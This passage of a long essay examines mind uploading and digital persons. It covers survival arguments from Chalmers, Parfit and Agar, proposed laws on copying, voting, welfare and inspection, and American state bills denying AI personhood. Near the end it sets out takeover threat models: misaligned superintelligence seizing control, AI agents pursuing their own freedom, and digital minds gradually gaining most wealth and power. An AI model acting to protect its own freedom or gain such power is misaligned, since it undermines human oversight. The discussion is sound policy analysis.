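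Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive the transfer. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter. Of these, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent that the person dies. Those who held a psychological theory of personal identity favoured survival by 67 per cent to 22, while those who held a biological theory favoured death by 70 to 12. The 2020 survey by Bourget and Chalmers asked about uploading itself, and about 54 per cent answered death and 27 per cent survival. Some of those who answered death may doubt that the upload would be conscious, rather than that it would be the same person.

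### The case for gradual transfer

Chalmers is more confident about gradual transfer. In his example, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that any one operation would kill him. But if he survives every operation, he is still Dave after a hundred months, when his brain is entirely artificial. Anyone who objects that a small replacement can kill a person has to explain why the regular death of ordinary neurons doesn't.

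Chalmers adds that Dave could stay awake throughout. Nobody could point to a moment when one stream of consciousness ended and another began, and Chalmers thinks a single continuous stream is very strong evidence that the same person is there.

He then speeds the operation up. If Dave can survive a replacement that takes years, he can presumably survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds. An instant replacement is destructive uploading, so Dave should survive that as well, which contradicts the argument about DigiDave. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before destructive uploading. He would happily choose gradual uploading over an increasingly slow life in a biological body, though no one has the technology for either kind of uploading.

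Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, objects to inferring that a person would survive a whole series of small replacements because they would seem to survive each one. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but eventually the heap is gone. Water cooled one degree at a time can stay liquid for many steps before it freezes. A person might likewise survive many replacements and then cease to exist at a critical point.

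These examples show that small steps alone prove little, but they are less effective against Chalmers's point about continuous experience. When water freezes, anyone can see the difference and physics can explain it, whereas Dave's friends would see no change and Dave would report none. Hauskeller would have to explain why one particular replacement ends a self when no earlier one harmed it.

Hauskeller also thinks it is conceivable, though perhaps not possible, that two selves could have the same mind. For example, two people absorbed in the same page of *Ulysses* might have the same thoughts and still be two people. He concludes that copying someone into a computer would very likely end the self, because only information can be copied and a self is not information.

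Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, compares uploading a person to faxing a page. A fax sends only information, and the machine at the other end prints a different page. A novel can survive this because any accurate copy is the same novel, but a painting cannot. Goldwater argues that uploading could save a person only if people are like novels, in which case one person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. Most theories of personal identity, including those based on memory, treat people as more like paintings.

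Goldwater also denies that gradual uploading is uploading. Replacing a sheet of paper fibre by fibre, however quickly, isn't faxing it. Replacing the parts of a brain may preserve the person, but he thinks this is no reason to believe that sending information to another machine would. So he rejects Chalmers's step from gradual to instant uploading.

The objection works well if the new parts stay in Dave's head. It is less clear that it works if a computer elsewhere takes over each neuron's work by radio, since by the end all of Dave's thinking happens outside his skull. That version moves his mind without starting a separate copy.

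Goldwater's distinction also raises a problem for backups. Suppose the woman survives gradual replacement and then loses her artificial brain in a fire. Restoring her from last week's file would be scanning and copying, not gradual replacement. If only gradual replacement preserves a person, the one who wakes up from the backup would be someone else. The transfer would therefore protect her from arthritis and ageing, but not from a fatal accident.

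Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, argues that a person would not survive even gradual replacement of the brain, because consciousness depends on energy-using processes in one particular body with its own history. An upload without such processes would feel nothing, and one with them would have a new consciousness of its own, so neither would continue the original person's life. Wang says we survive the ordinary turnover of cells because a living brain repairs and regulates itself, whereas engineers would be replacing the system that does this. This is a clear reason to treat natural and artificial replacement differently, but only for readers who already accept that consciousness depends on this kind of self-maintenance.

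*Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010) argues, by contrast, that a gradual transfer is unnecessary. Surgeons treating some brain aneurysms cool the patient's brain to about 10°C and stop the blood flow for up to an hour. Neurons stop communicating, yet patients recover and lead normal lives, so people can survive a complete break in consciousness. Hayworth thinks our identity lies in the memories and skills stored in the connections between our neurons, which a scan could preserve. He considers the sense of a unique self at each moment a useful illusion.

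The operation shows that a person can survive a break in consciousness. Because these patients wake up with the same brain they had before, it doesn't show that a person can survive without that brain.

### Whether identity is what matters

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a solution to the problem of two copies in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half in a new body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be identical to both, because they are two different people. But if only one half had survived, most of us would say that he had survived, and it would be odd if the success of the second half meant that he had died. Parfit concluded that what matters is whether someone in the future continues the man's memories, intentions and character, not whether that person is identical to him. Two people can both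 continue them.

On this view, the woman has little reason to fear destructive uploading if the emulation is conscious. Whether the emulation would really be her matters less, because it would have what she cares about in surviving. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply to the argument about BioDave and DigiDave, though he notes that it raises uncomfortable questions about whether both have the same rights.

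It also has a consequence many people would find hard to accept. Suppose the woman goes through a non-destructive scan. She wakes in the clinic with her arthritis unchanged and hears that her emulation is awake and free of pain. A doctor then offers to kill her painlessly, since the emulation has all her memories except those of the last few minutes. Parfit thought dying in a case like this was about as good as ordinary survival. Most people would probably refuse the offer, and the temporary copy in Karnofsky's sketch objected to a similar arrangement.

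Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, agrees that personal identity isn't what matters. He cares instead about whether any future experiences will be his. To explain this, he imagines a cable that makes your brain mirror his, so that you see and feel exactly what he does. You would each still have your own experiences. He thinks there is a definite answer to whether an upload's experiences would be his, but that we can't find it with any theory we have.

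### Agar's wager

Nicholas Agar thinks this kind of uncertainty is enough reason to refuse uploading. His argument in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar 2011) starts from John Searle's Chinese room. A man in a room who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. People outside think he understands the language, but he doesn't, and Searle concludes that following a program never gives a computer understanding either.

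Agar's argument requires only some chance that Searle is right. If the woman stays biological, she lives whether or not Searle is right, with whatever improvements doctors can make without replacing her brain. If she uploads and Searle is wrong, she gains a longer life, a better intellect and freedom from disease. If she uploads and Searle is right, she dies and a machine without consciousness takes her place.

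Suppose, for illustration, that staying biological is worth 1, a successful upload 3 and death 0. If an upload succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise results in death, its expected value is 3*p*, so uploading is better than staying biological only if *p* is more than one third.

Agar claims that uploading is irrational if there is a 20 per cent chance, or even less, that Searle is right. With these numbers, uploading is still rational at 20 per cent, because an 80 per cent chance of success gives it an expected value of 2.4. For Agar's claim to hold at 20 per cent, a successful upload would have to be worth less than 1.25 times as much as staying. He thinks the difference in value could be that small, because people who can upload may also have de Grey's rejuvenation treatments. They could also replace some parts of the brain, such as those that process vision, and keep the parts essential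 to conscious thought. Anyone attracted by Karnofsky's list of benefits will think the difference is larger.

But Agar's figure covers only the chance that an upload would be conscious, and *p* must also include the chance that it would be her. If she thinks the upload has an 80 per cent chance of being conscious and, if conscious, a 50 per cent chance of being her, *p* is 40 per cent and she should accept, though only narrowly. If she puts both chances at 50 per cent, *p* is 25 per cent and she should refuse.

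In *Searle's Wager*, Neil Levy replies that a rule against doing anything that might entail death can't guide anyone, because it would forbid too many actions, such as driving to a friend's house. This is a good objection to Agar's remark that a chance above zero is "all that the Wager requires". It doesn't affect the version of the Wager that uses probabilities and values, which we can also apply to driving.

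Someone who is dying gives up little by uploading, so she can accept a much lower chance that it will work. Gäb thinks she should probably upload even without knowing whether it works, because she has nothing to lose, though she could end up worse off than dead if whoever runs the upload is cruel.

### The same sum for people created digitally

A couple might also have to choose between a biological child and a digital one. If the biological child's life is worth 1, and the digital child's is worth 3 if she is conscious and 0 if she isn't, they should again choose the digital child only if the chance of success is above one third. Here success requires only that she be conscious, since nobody has to survive a transfer. If they give that a 50 per cent chance, the digital child has an expected value of 1.5. If the same couple give themselves only a 25 per cent chance of surviving an upload,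 they could reasonably stay biological and have a digital child.

A zero also means something different here. A failed upload deprives someone of the life she would have had, but if a digital child isn't conscious, there is no one to suffer. The parents would still have spent years loving and raising a machine that felt nothing, probably without ever finding out. On the impartial view, the world would also have lost the good life that a biological child could have had instead.

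Across a whole society, the failures would be correlated, because if digital people of a certain design can't be conscious, none of them are. Suppose humanity thinks digital people have an 80 per cent chance of being conscious and replaces itself with them completely. Using the same values, the expected value is 2.4, compared with 1 for staying biological. But there is also a 20 per cent chance of a future in which cities are busy, scientists publish and families hold funerals, though nobody is conscious.

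Someone who cares only about expected value might accept that gamble. A cautious society could keep a tenth of its people biological, which would lower the expected value from 2.4 to 2.26 but ensure that somebody was conscious. It could also spread the risk by building digital people in different ways. Chips connected like neurons would help if Tononi is right, and very detailed simulations would help if Godfrey-Smith is right that chemistry matters. If Seth is right, only the biological tenth would be certain to feel anything.

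## Which laws would have to differ for digital and biological persons

Legislators may have to decide how to treat digital persons before anyone can tell whether they are conscious. Bostrom and Shulman suggest starting from a principle of substrate non-discrimination. Under this principle, two beings have equal moral status if they work in the same way, feel the same things and "differ only in the substrate of their implementation". Equal moral status means that their interests count equally for their own sake. Under a companion principle about origins, a person created by copying has the same status as one who was born and grew up.

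Someone who thinks only living things can feel could accept this principle and still deny that it protects any software, because they believe no program has the same experience as a human. We can use the principle to work out what follows if digital persons are conscious, but not to determine whether they are.

Bostrom and Shulman add that equal status doesn't require equal rules. A hospital with one dose of a life-saving drug may give it to a young patient rather than an old one because the young patient has more to gain, even though both matter equally. Similarly, the ease of copying a digital person may justify different rules about reproduction. They also allow that society may have to narrow the principle to something most people will accept. That concession is risky because majorities have often found it politically convenient to exclude people. One safeguard is to ask whether a rule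 would also apply to a biological person with the same abilities. For example, a fair voting law would also have to cover a biological woman who could duplicate herself overnight.

### Votes for people who can copy themselves

Suppose a digital candidate in a country of ten million voters copies herself, and she and all her copies do the same every hour. After 23 hours there are 8.4 million of her, and after 24 there are 16.8 million, which is a majority of voters.

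Each copy has to run only long enough to vote, so she wouldn't need 16.8 million computers. If voting takes a minute and a copy uses one kilowatt, the lowest of the earlier estimates, about 12,000 computers could run all the copies in a day, using roughly $28,000 of electricity. At a megawatt per copy, the electricity would cost $28 million, still much less than an American presidential campaign costs.

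Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate their production. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the problems that very rapid AI progress would bring, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that giving every AI instance a vote would hand most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

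Alternatively, each original could have a single vote, which all her copies share. This would be reasonable on an election day when the copies are a few hours old and agree about everything, but unfair thirty years later, when they live in different cities and support different parties. Identical twins also start out very similar, but they don't share a vote. The rule would also hurt victims of crime, since a thief who made 999 illegal copies of a woman would cut her share of the vote to a thousandth. And it would do little about people designed from scratch, because a company could vary each one slightly and call them all originals.

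The argument that identical lives don't add up doesn't support the rule, because voters read different news and meet different people, so their lives aren't identical. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks whether running the same conscious life many times is worth that many lives or only about one. He is discussing emulations that are sealed off from the outside world and receive exactly the same inputs, so their lives never diverge. Bostrom and Shulman think that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one. Even someone who disagrees and would count Kent's replicas only once has no reason to count voters that way.

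Kent also argues that the problem could arise without any plot, because scanning a brain probably costs much more than copying the resulting file. It would then be cheaper to make a million emulations of one person than one emulation each of a million people.

The law could also make a new copy wait 18 years to vote, as a baby does, by which time she may no longer agree with her original. It would have to specify whether to count calendar years or the years she experiences. Someone running a thousand times faster than a human would experience 18 years in less than a week, but if the law counted calendar years, she would experience 18,000 years without a vote. The law would also have to require copies to keep running during the wait, because otherwise a political party could make them 18 years before an election and store them until then. At a kilowatt each, running all 16.8 million copies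 for 18 years would take about $265 billion of electricity. That cost would deter most conspirators, unless the copies had jobs and paid for themselves.

The last option is to keep one vote per person and limit copying. Somebody would have to enforce the limit on every computer that could run a person, and a country that enforces it may lose business to neighbours that don't. Some people would make illegal copies anyway. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society might restrict the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them. But this would punish the copies for how somebody else created them.

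A limit on copying combined with a waiting period in calendar years is probably the least bad of these arrangements. The limit would prevent a sudden takeover, and the wait would give copies made within the limit time to become different people. The wait would still be hard on digital people who run faster than biological ones, because each calendar year would feel longer to them.

### Income support and limits on reproduction

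A guaranteed income would have the same weakness. Suppose a government pays each resident $10,000 a year. If a digital person costs $5,000 a year to run, each new copy brings in $5,000 a year more than she costs. Whoever keeps the difference, whether the copy, her maker or her host, has a reason to make another.

As the population grows, each person's share of the budget falls. Copying remains profitable until there are twenty million people receiving $5,000 each. If better hardware cuts the cost of running a digital person to $100 a year, the population can grow to a billion, with each person receiving $100. Biological residents couldn't live on that. Raising taxes would delay the fall without stopping it, because a larger budget would support more copies.

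Biological populations can also outgrow a welfare system, but only over generations. Bostrom and Shulman say that a universal safety net for digital minds would require limits on their reproduction in the short run. Other entitlements could cause the same problem. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), an article on American laws about who can be a person, mentions that giving huge numbers of AIs a right to electricity could drain material resources.

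A government could require anyone who copies a digital person to set aside money for the copy's support first. At a real return of 2 per cent, a fund of $250,000 would pay $5,000 a year indefinitely. But then only rich digital people could reproduce, while biological people could have children whatever they earned. A fairer system might let every digital person create one other person during some fixed period, with public support guaranteed for both. This would still restrict digital people's freedom to reproduce more than most countries restrict biological people's.

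Limits on copying would also protect the people it creates. Biological parents usually love their children, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that companies and states may not love the digital minds they create. Bostrom and Shulman would therefore forbid creating minds whose lives would not be good enough, even if those minds would consent. Employers might, for instance, copy one unusually compliant worker until her copies formed a large exploited underclass, all of whom had agreed to the job. A designer could also build a miserable person who approved of having been created.

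### Stealing a person

Bostrom and Shulman say that software piracy can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking when the software is a digital person. Pirating a film deprives its owner of money, but running a pirated copy of a digital person creates a second person, who wakes up on the thief's computer and can't leave. Each illegal copy would be a separate victim who didn't exist before the crime.

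If police seized an illegal copy of a digital person, destroying it as they can a pirated film would kill a victim of the crime. If they released the copy, she would remember the original's home, marriage and savings but have no legal claim to them. The law would therefore have to provide people created by illegal copying with money and a new identity.

The theft could also ruin the original financially. Bostrom and Shulman note that a group of copies may earn their living from their valuable skills, and that if a state's wealth consisted of such skills, one act of piracy could destroy much of it. They suggest that the law might even stop individual copies from selling the valuable software they embody. If training a worker cost $200,000 and any of her copies could sell the trained file for $100, nobody would pay for the training. Such a ban would be an unusually severe restriction on digital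 workers, since a human surgeon may teach her skills to anyone.

Copying would also complicate punishment. Bostrom and Shulman note that we already hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and suggest that related copies might share responsibility. If a woman commits fraud on Monday and copies herself on Tuesday, both people remember committing it, and both could be considered the culprit. If she copies herself the Sunday before, the copy is innocent, however similar the two are. The woman could exploit this by sending the money to the copy and deleting herself.

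Digital minds who cared only about their group might accept that trade, and the threat of personal punishment would not deter them. Bostrom and Shulman say the law might have to punish the group or its creators instead. Punishing creators is a modest extension of product liability, but punishing the group could mean punishing members who did nothing wrong.

Speed creates a further problem for prison sentences. A prisoner running at a thousand times human speed would experience ten years in less than four days, so a sentence of ten years in her time would protect her victims for only those few days. If she served ten calendar years at that speed, she would experience ten thousand. Courts would have to measure her punishment by the time she experiences and the public's safety by calendar time, or order the prison to run her at human speed. They could also pause her for ten years. She would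 experience no punishment while paused, but her friends would have moved on without her by the time she woke.

### Searching a computer that someone lives in

Nobody could enforce these laws without knowing what runs on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman would therefore let society monitor any computer that can run digital minds, and they compare this to the services that protect children from abuse at home. If most people lived and worked in computers, minimum-wage and worker-safety laws would have to apply there too.

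How much monitoring this would require depends on how much computing power a digital person needs. If the minimum is 10¹⁸ operations a second, inspectors could concentrate on data centres. If 10¹⁵ is enough, a person could run on a single advanced AI chip, and inspectors might have to search offices and homes. Stored people would be even easier to hide. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that storing a human brain would take about 100 terabytes at one byte per synapse, which would fit on a handful of hard drives.

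The privacy objection to searches is stronger for digital people than for biological ones. Anyone who can read everything on the computer a digital woman runs on can read her mind, whereas police who search a biological woman's house don't learn what she is thinking. Bostrom and Shulman think regulators might sometimes need to read an AI's mind, because a sufficiently powerful AI could create conscious beings within its own thoughts and abuse them.

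To reconcile inspection with privacy, they propose giving a digital mind full access to a computer to look for crimes. It would report only whether it found any and then erase its memories of the inspection, whereas a human inspector could only promise secrecy. The digital inspector's source code could be public, so that the owner, the residents and the state could all check what it would look for.

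The report would still have to be very limited. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from about a million, so an official who could keep sending the inspector back with new questions could learn almost anything. The questions would have to be fixed by law, and the law itself would have to be decent, because a government that made dissent a crime could use the same inspector to find dissidents.

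If the inspector runs on the suspect's machine, a hostile host could tamper with it. If it runs on the state's machine, the private data would have to leave the building, and everyone would have to trust the state to run the published code. Secure hardware might solve this, but current enclaves can fail when an attacker has physical possession of the machine.

If the inspector is a person, wiping a week of its memories could harm it, much like ending the temporary copy in Karnofsky's sketch, who didn't want to stop existing after a day's work. An inspector that wasn't conscious would avoid this harm, but we might not be able to tell whether it was conscious.

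Encryption makes the conflict worse. Christiano's obfuscated home would keep out inspectors as well as cruel hosts, and a criminal could use the same method to hide a prisoner. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that cryptography may make some things easier to conceal. A state could require a copy of every digital person's key, but then anyone who stole the keys could read every digital person. It could instead let adults live in homes that nobody can inspect, provided an inspector confirmed before each home was sealed that no one else was inside.

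### What American states have already decided

Some American states have already passed laws about what can be a legal person, meaning something that can hold legal rights or duties. Matthew Liebman, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, explains that on the dominant theory almost anything can qualify. Corporations, ships and towns already do. The concept would therefore allow a state to recognise a digital person.

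Idaho was the first to pass such a law, in 2022. According to Liebman, its sponsor warned colleagues about an orangutan with personhood and a planned Texas brothel whose robots would have had workers' rights. Her first draft denied personhood to animals and inanimate objects, categories that arguably included humans and corporations. She introduced a new version within a week. The enacted law, *Personhood Status* (2022) in the Idaho Code, provides that environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Corporations and other legal entities that Idaho already recognised keep their status.

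The statute doesn't define artificial intelligence. Suppose the woman of fifty lives in Idaho and uploads. Her lawyer could argue that her mind isn't artificial intelligence because nobody designed it, and that she isn't asking the state to grant her personhood because she has had it since birth. The state could reply that she is a computer program, and that the woman who had personhood died in the scanner. The court would then have to decide whether people survive uploading, a question philosophers have not settled.

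Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), which took effect that year, makes her second argument harder. It forbids courts, legislators and other state bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence, which it too leaves undefined. It defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, and its list of excluded things ends with any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being. Domains are the broadest groups into which biologists classify living things, so an emulation probably doesn't belong to one. Whether the ban covers her would therefore depend mainly on whether she counts as artificial intelligence or as an inanimate object.

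Someone who transferred gradually would have a better case for legal personhood in Utah. If surgeons replaced her neurons one by one and left the rest of her body alive, she would presumably still be a member of *Homo sapiens*, even with a wholly artificial brain, while the same mind in a data centre might have no rights.

Utah's ban covers obligations as well as rights. If it applied to emulations, they could not be bound by contracts or sued for fraud. Anyone they cheated would have to sue the host or another legal person.

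The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that had introduced or enacted laws of this kind by June 2026. The count includes North Dakota, but Liebman points out that legislators there removed the prohibition before passing the bill in 2023. The enacted law contains only a general definition of "person" for interpreting other statutes, so North Dakota has not ruled out recognising an emulation as a person.

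Ohio's bill is much more likely to cover an emulation. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) applies to software, machines and systems "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", including learning and problem solving, as an emulation does. *Ohio House Bill 469*, an online commentary, quotes a clause declaring AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state". Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, adds that AI systems could not marry, own property, lead a business or bear liability. A woman from Cleveland who uploaded would lose her marriage and her house, and would legally be nonsentient. The bill was still pending in June 2026.

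A Missouri bill heard in March 2026 would similarly declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from being spouses, company officers or property owners (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). Whether it would cover emulations depends on how it defines an AI system. The ban on company officers would close a possible loophole in Idaho, where an emulation might be unable to own a computer but able to run a company that owned one. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's statute conflicts with the legal personhood of corporations operated by AI.

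Oklahoma's House passed its bill to deny AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes the sponsor, Cody Maynard, who said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". This is a reasonable view of a tool but an odd view of a person who has uploaded. The bills seem to have been written for chatbots, which explains why their sponsors gave so little thought to emulations.

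*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, observes that the states with laws against AI personhood have also declared embryos to be people. Some supporters of embryo personhood appeal to what an embryo could become. By that reasoning, a stored brain scan would also have a claim to personhood, since it could become a person if somebody ran it. A legislator could answer that an embryo, unlike a file, is already a human organism. That position is consistent, but it bases personhood on biology rather than potential, and it rejects substrate non-discrimination.

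### Rights that only digital people would need

MacAskill and Moorhouse think digital people will have no legal protection by default and that almost nobody has considered what protection would suit them. They see a case for rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. These rights, nearly the reverse of the Ohio bill, would give digital people peaceful ways to get what they want, and so less reason to seize power. But MacAskill and Moorhouse don't favour granting as many rights as possible, because some could make it easier for digital people to take control legally.

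Other rights on their list have no close human equivalent. They suggest a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded, because anyone with a saved copy can bring a digital person back. A biological person can usually leave such conditions permanently by quitting a job or dying.

The ban would be hard to apply to older backups. Suppose a woman decides on Friday that she never wants to be run again, but her backup from Monday records no such wish. If Friday's decision applies to that backup, one terrible week could end a life she might have wanted to resume. If it doesn't, her host can keep restarting her from the backup.

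Bostrom and Shulman propose using backups as a safeguard. Before a digital person makes a lasting change to her mind, an earlier saved version of her could observe the effects and approve or veto the change. This would help with changes that remove the wish to undo them, such as becoming extremely loyal to a political movement. But the earlier version would also be a person, and someone would have to decide what happens to her afterward.

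MacAskill and Moorhouse would also set minimum standards for the design of digital minds. A sentient digital mind should be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that it wants to leave. These standards would stop designers from avoiding complaints by building minds that are unable to complain. Companies have a motive to build such minds, and they may train AI systems to prefer servitude or to deny being sentient, whether or not they are.

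They also suggest banning attempts to simulate any living person without that person's consent. One reason is that a criminal could extort parents by threatening to torture a simulation of their daughter, and they might pay even if they weren't sure the simulation could feel. The ban would need to distinguish an emulation from a model that merely imitates someone, or it might forbid a chatbot that does impressions. But a sufficiently detailed imitation might also be conscious, and people could make one without a brain scan.

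A rule that requires consent only from living people leaves out the dead, who may have had equally strong views. Extending the rule to them would prevent families from reviving relatives who never wrote down their wishes. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the dead might benefit from more or less accurate replicas of themselves, but a strict consent rule would make it a crime to create most such replicas. Countries already differ on a similar question in organ donation law, which is how to treat people who left no instructions.

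### Whether human categories fit

Zack Davis doubts that lists of rights are the correct approach. In his *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, he objects that Bostrom and Shulman describe many ways digital minds could differ from us but still rely on human ideas such as consent, freedom of speech and compensation. Humans hate coercion because evolution gave us needs that coercion frustrates. The designers of a digital mind choose its needs, so they are more like the environment in which a species evolves than like a king who must respect his subjects' rights.

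Davis imagines a political campaign that trains AIs to argue with voters on social media. The candidate loses, but the AIs keep posting. If they have moral status, we could ask whether a ban would violate their freedom of speech, but Davis thinks that question misses what matters to them. A silenced human still has food, friends and air, but these AIs were trained only to persuade, so silence might feel like suffocation to them. The mistake was to create minds that wanted something nobody else would want after the election.

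Davis has a similar objection to Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that society may owe compensation to AIs that serve it well. If an AI wants only what its users want, it is unclear what it would spend the money on. If it wants something for itself, it isn't fully aligned with them in his sense.

One of the two replied that the "Propositions" were the remains of an abandoned book. He admitted that analogies to familiar things probably work poorly in this area, but he thought reasoning from first principles might go wrong just as often, and he preferred to use both.

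Davis's criticism applies to some kinds of digital person more than others. An emulated human has human needs and would hate captivity as anyone else would, so most existing rights would suit her once legislators had dealt with copying and speed. A person-like AI might have needs that no human shares. For her, rules about which desires designers may give her would matter more than rights to act on those desires. MacAskill and Moorhouse's design standards are a start, but they assume that a well-made mind would sometimes want to refuse or leave. An AI who sincerely never wanted to do either would still meet the standards, and it would be hard to tell whether her designers had made her happy or only easy to use.

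## Whether AI governance must settle the question soon

Legislators writing rules for AI in 2026 might want to leave the question of digital people to their successors. Nobody has made a digital person yet, and the rules needed now may not depend on whether future people should be digital.

### The case for waiting

Lawmakers can base most rules for AI on what a system can do. If a program can break into a power station's computers, its developers should have to test and contain it, whether it is a chatbot or an emulated human mind. Lawmakers can base welfare rules on what a system might feel. A law against torturing anything with a reasonable chance of feeling pain would protect a digital person without implying that anyone ought to become one.

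She may also have plenty of time, since Schons expects the first human emulation to take decades. Anyone writing a law on hosting or inspection now would have to guess how much computing a digital person needs.

Later generations will know more, and AI could help them decide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a common view of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. On this view, if superintelligence has goals its makers never intended, it will take over and our plans for digital people won't matter. If it is aligned, meaning it reliably does what we want, it can solve our other problems for us. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view as a general rule but accept it in some cases. For example, there is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon search much faster.

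An AI adviser might work out how much detail an emulation needs, or find a mistake in a theory of consciousness. It would help less with disagreements about values. Two people could accept all its findings and still disagree about whether a digital child with a better life should take the place of a biological one.

Governments could also stop anyone from creating digital minds in the meantime. Caviola and Saad asked experts to rate a ban lasting until 2040 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good). The median answer was 5, and only 8 of the 65 who answered thought the ban would be bad. Supporters said that society would lose little by waiting, because it could still benefit from AI that isn't conscious. Opponents worried that digital minds would then arrive when the stakes were higher. Caviola and Saad told the experts to ignore enforcement, but enforcing a ban would be a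 serious problem because a company could create a conscious system without knowing it.

### What gets decided in the meantime

Caviola points out that if legislators wait, a court could interpret an existing law as covering certain digital minds. A single ruling might entitle them to wages, contracts, public services and fair legal procedures. Reversing it ten years later would be hard, because by then digital workers would have savings and debts, and other people would have signed contracts with them.

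Companies make such decisions even earlier, when they train AI systems, because training influences what a system says about itself. Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey suggested that digital minds might inherit beliefs from earlier models, including the belief that they have no experiences. If a company trains its models to deny being conscious for convenience, a conscious successor might repeat that denial when legislators later ask whether it is conscious.

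Control of computing is another example. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to keep data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, because companies or states with a temporary lead could otherwise make it permanent. Today's data centre owners could become the first hosts of digital people, though they may not be thinking about that now. Chips last only a few years, so this year's purchases won't determine who hosts anyone in 2050, but land, power connections and the profits from being early last longer.

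People can also agree on fair rules more easily before they know who will benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two countries racing to build superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but once one country has won, it will have no such reason to share. Similarly, people today don't know whether their grandchildren will be digital, so they have a reason to want laws that are fair to both forms. The richest families will lose that reason once they have uploaded and know which laws suit them.

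AI could also bring emulation forward. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, although fields that need slow experiments would speed up less. Suppose the first human emulation needs 22 more years of work at the present pace, half computing and half laboratory work on tissue. If AI makes the computing ten times faster but can't speed up the laboratory work, the project will take about 12 years. If AI also doubles the speed of the laboratory work, it will take less than 7. Since treaties can take years to negotiate, a government that waited for a convincing emulated mouse might start too late.

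### How biological people could lose control by consent

Caviola thinks much depends on what digital minds want. A willing digital servant wants only to serve its owner. It accepts that someone owns it, can switch it off and owes it no wages. Society might protect such servants from cruelty, as it protects pets, and grant them nothing more. A self-determining digital mind wants freedom, pay and civil rights, as most humans do. An emulated human would be self-determining from the start. Caviola expects a continuum between the two kinds.

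People could have many reasons to create self-determining minds. Someone who uploads will want to stay free, and most parents would want the same for a digital child. A lonely customer may find a digital companion unconvincing if it has no wishes of its own, and a grieving family may want a copy of their father that is as stubborn as he was. Some people will object to building minds that enjoy servitude, so companies may build independent ones instead. Self-determining minds could also arise by accident, if AI agents pursue long-term goals more effectively when they protect their own freedom, or if servants that can revise their values gradually come to want more.

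Caviola's argument about what could happen next runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people come to believe that these minds are conscious and that owning them is like slavery.
2. Voters, courts or companies give them pay, property and eventually political rights.
3. They work more efficiently than biological people and come to outnumber them, so they gain most of the wealth and votes.
4. They decide how much of the world's resources biological people may keep.

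Biological people could lose power to digital people without anyone seizing it, by giving it up in steps that each seem fair. Most discussions of losing control to AI are about systems with alien goals, but this could happen even if the digital people were honest, law-abiding and much like us.

The third step is not certain. Caviola notes that easy copying could push digital workers' wages down to the cost of their hardware, as in Hanson's economy, which would leave them numerous but poor. They could get rich if chips were scarce, if they owned the rights to their skills and personalities, or if the law restricted copying. Limiting copying to protect elections would therefore also help existing digital workers get rich, so a government that wanted to prevent both kinds of dominance would need other measures too.

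Digital people might not need a majority to dominate politics. Caviola suggests that some could be more fanatical than any human has ever been, which would make them unusually good at sustaining a political movement. Biological people who owned willing servants could use them to compete economically, but the servants probably wouldn't have votes.

Even shared values might not protect biological people. Caviola imagines that giving one group of humans good lives would cost a trillion dollars. People who cared about the group might still decide to phase it out humanely. If digital people could live equally well on far fewer resources, they might see biological people in the same way. Shiller would welcome such a replacement, but most people alive today probably wouldn't.

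How persuasive the example is depends on how rich the people paying are. A trillion dollars is a little under 1 per cent of what the world produces in a year. In an economy ten thousand times larger, it would be less than a millionth of annual output, and most people would presumably pay. Caviola accepts that digital people might keep us if doing so took a negligible share of their resources. They might also feel about us as people feel about their grandparents, value us as we would value living mammoths, or respect our rights out of habit, as many British people respect the monarchy.

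A simpler reason to doubt that shared values are enough is that people with the same values can still have conflicting interests. Two mothers who each put their own child first can, for that very reason, compete for the last place at a school. A digital mother who loved her children as a biological mother does would vote for cheaper computing, even if it made farmland more expensive. It would therefore help more if digital people cared about biological people in particular. Caviola suggests designing them with values such as loyalty and respect for norms, but that would mean choosing their political loyalties for them. Giving an emulated human such values would also require editing her mind.

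### How much support digital minds might get

Caviola and Saad asked their experts about the second step. The experts had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to forecast public opinion ten years after its creation. The table gives their median answers.

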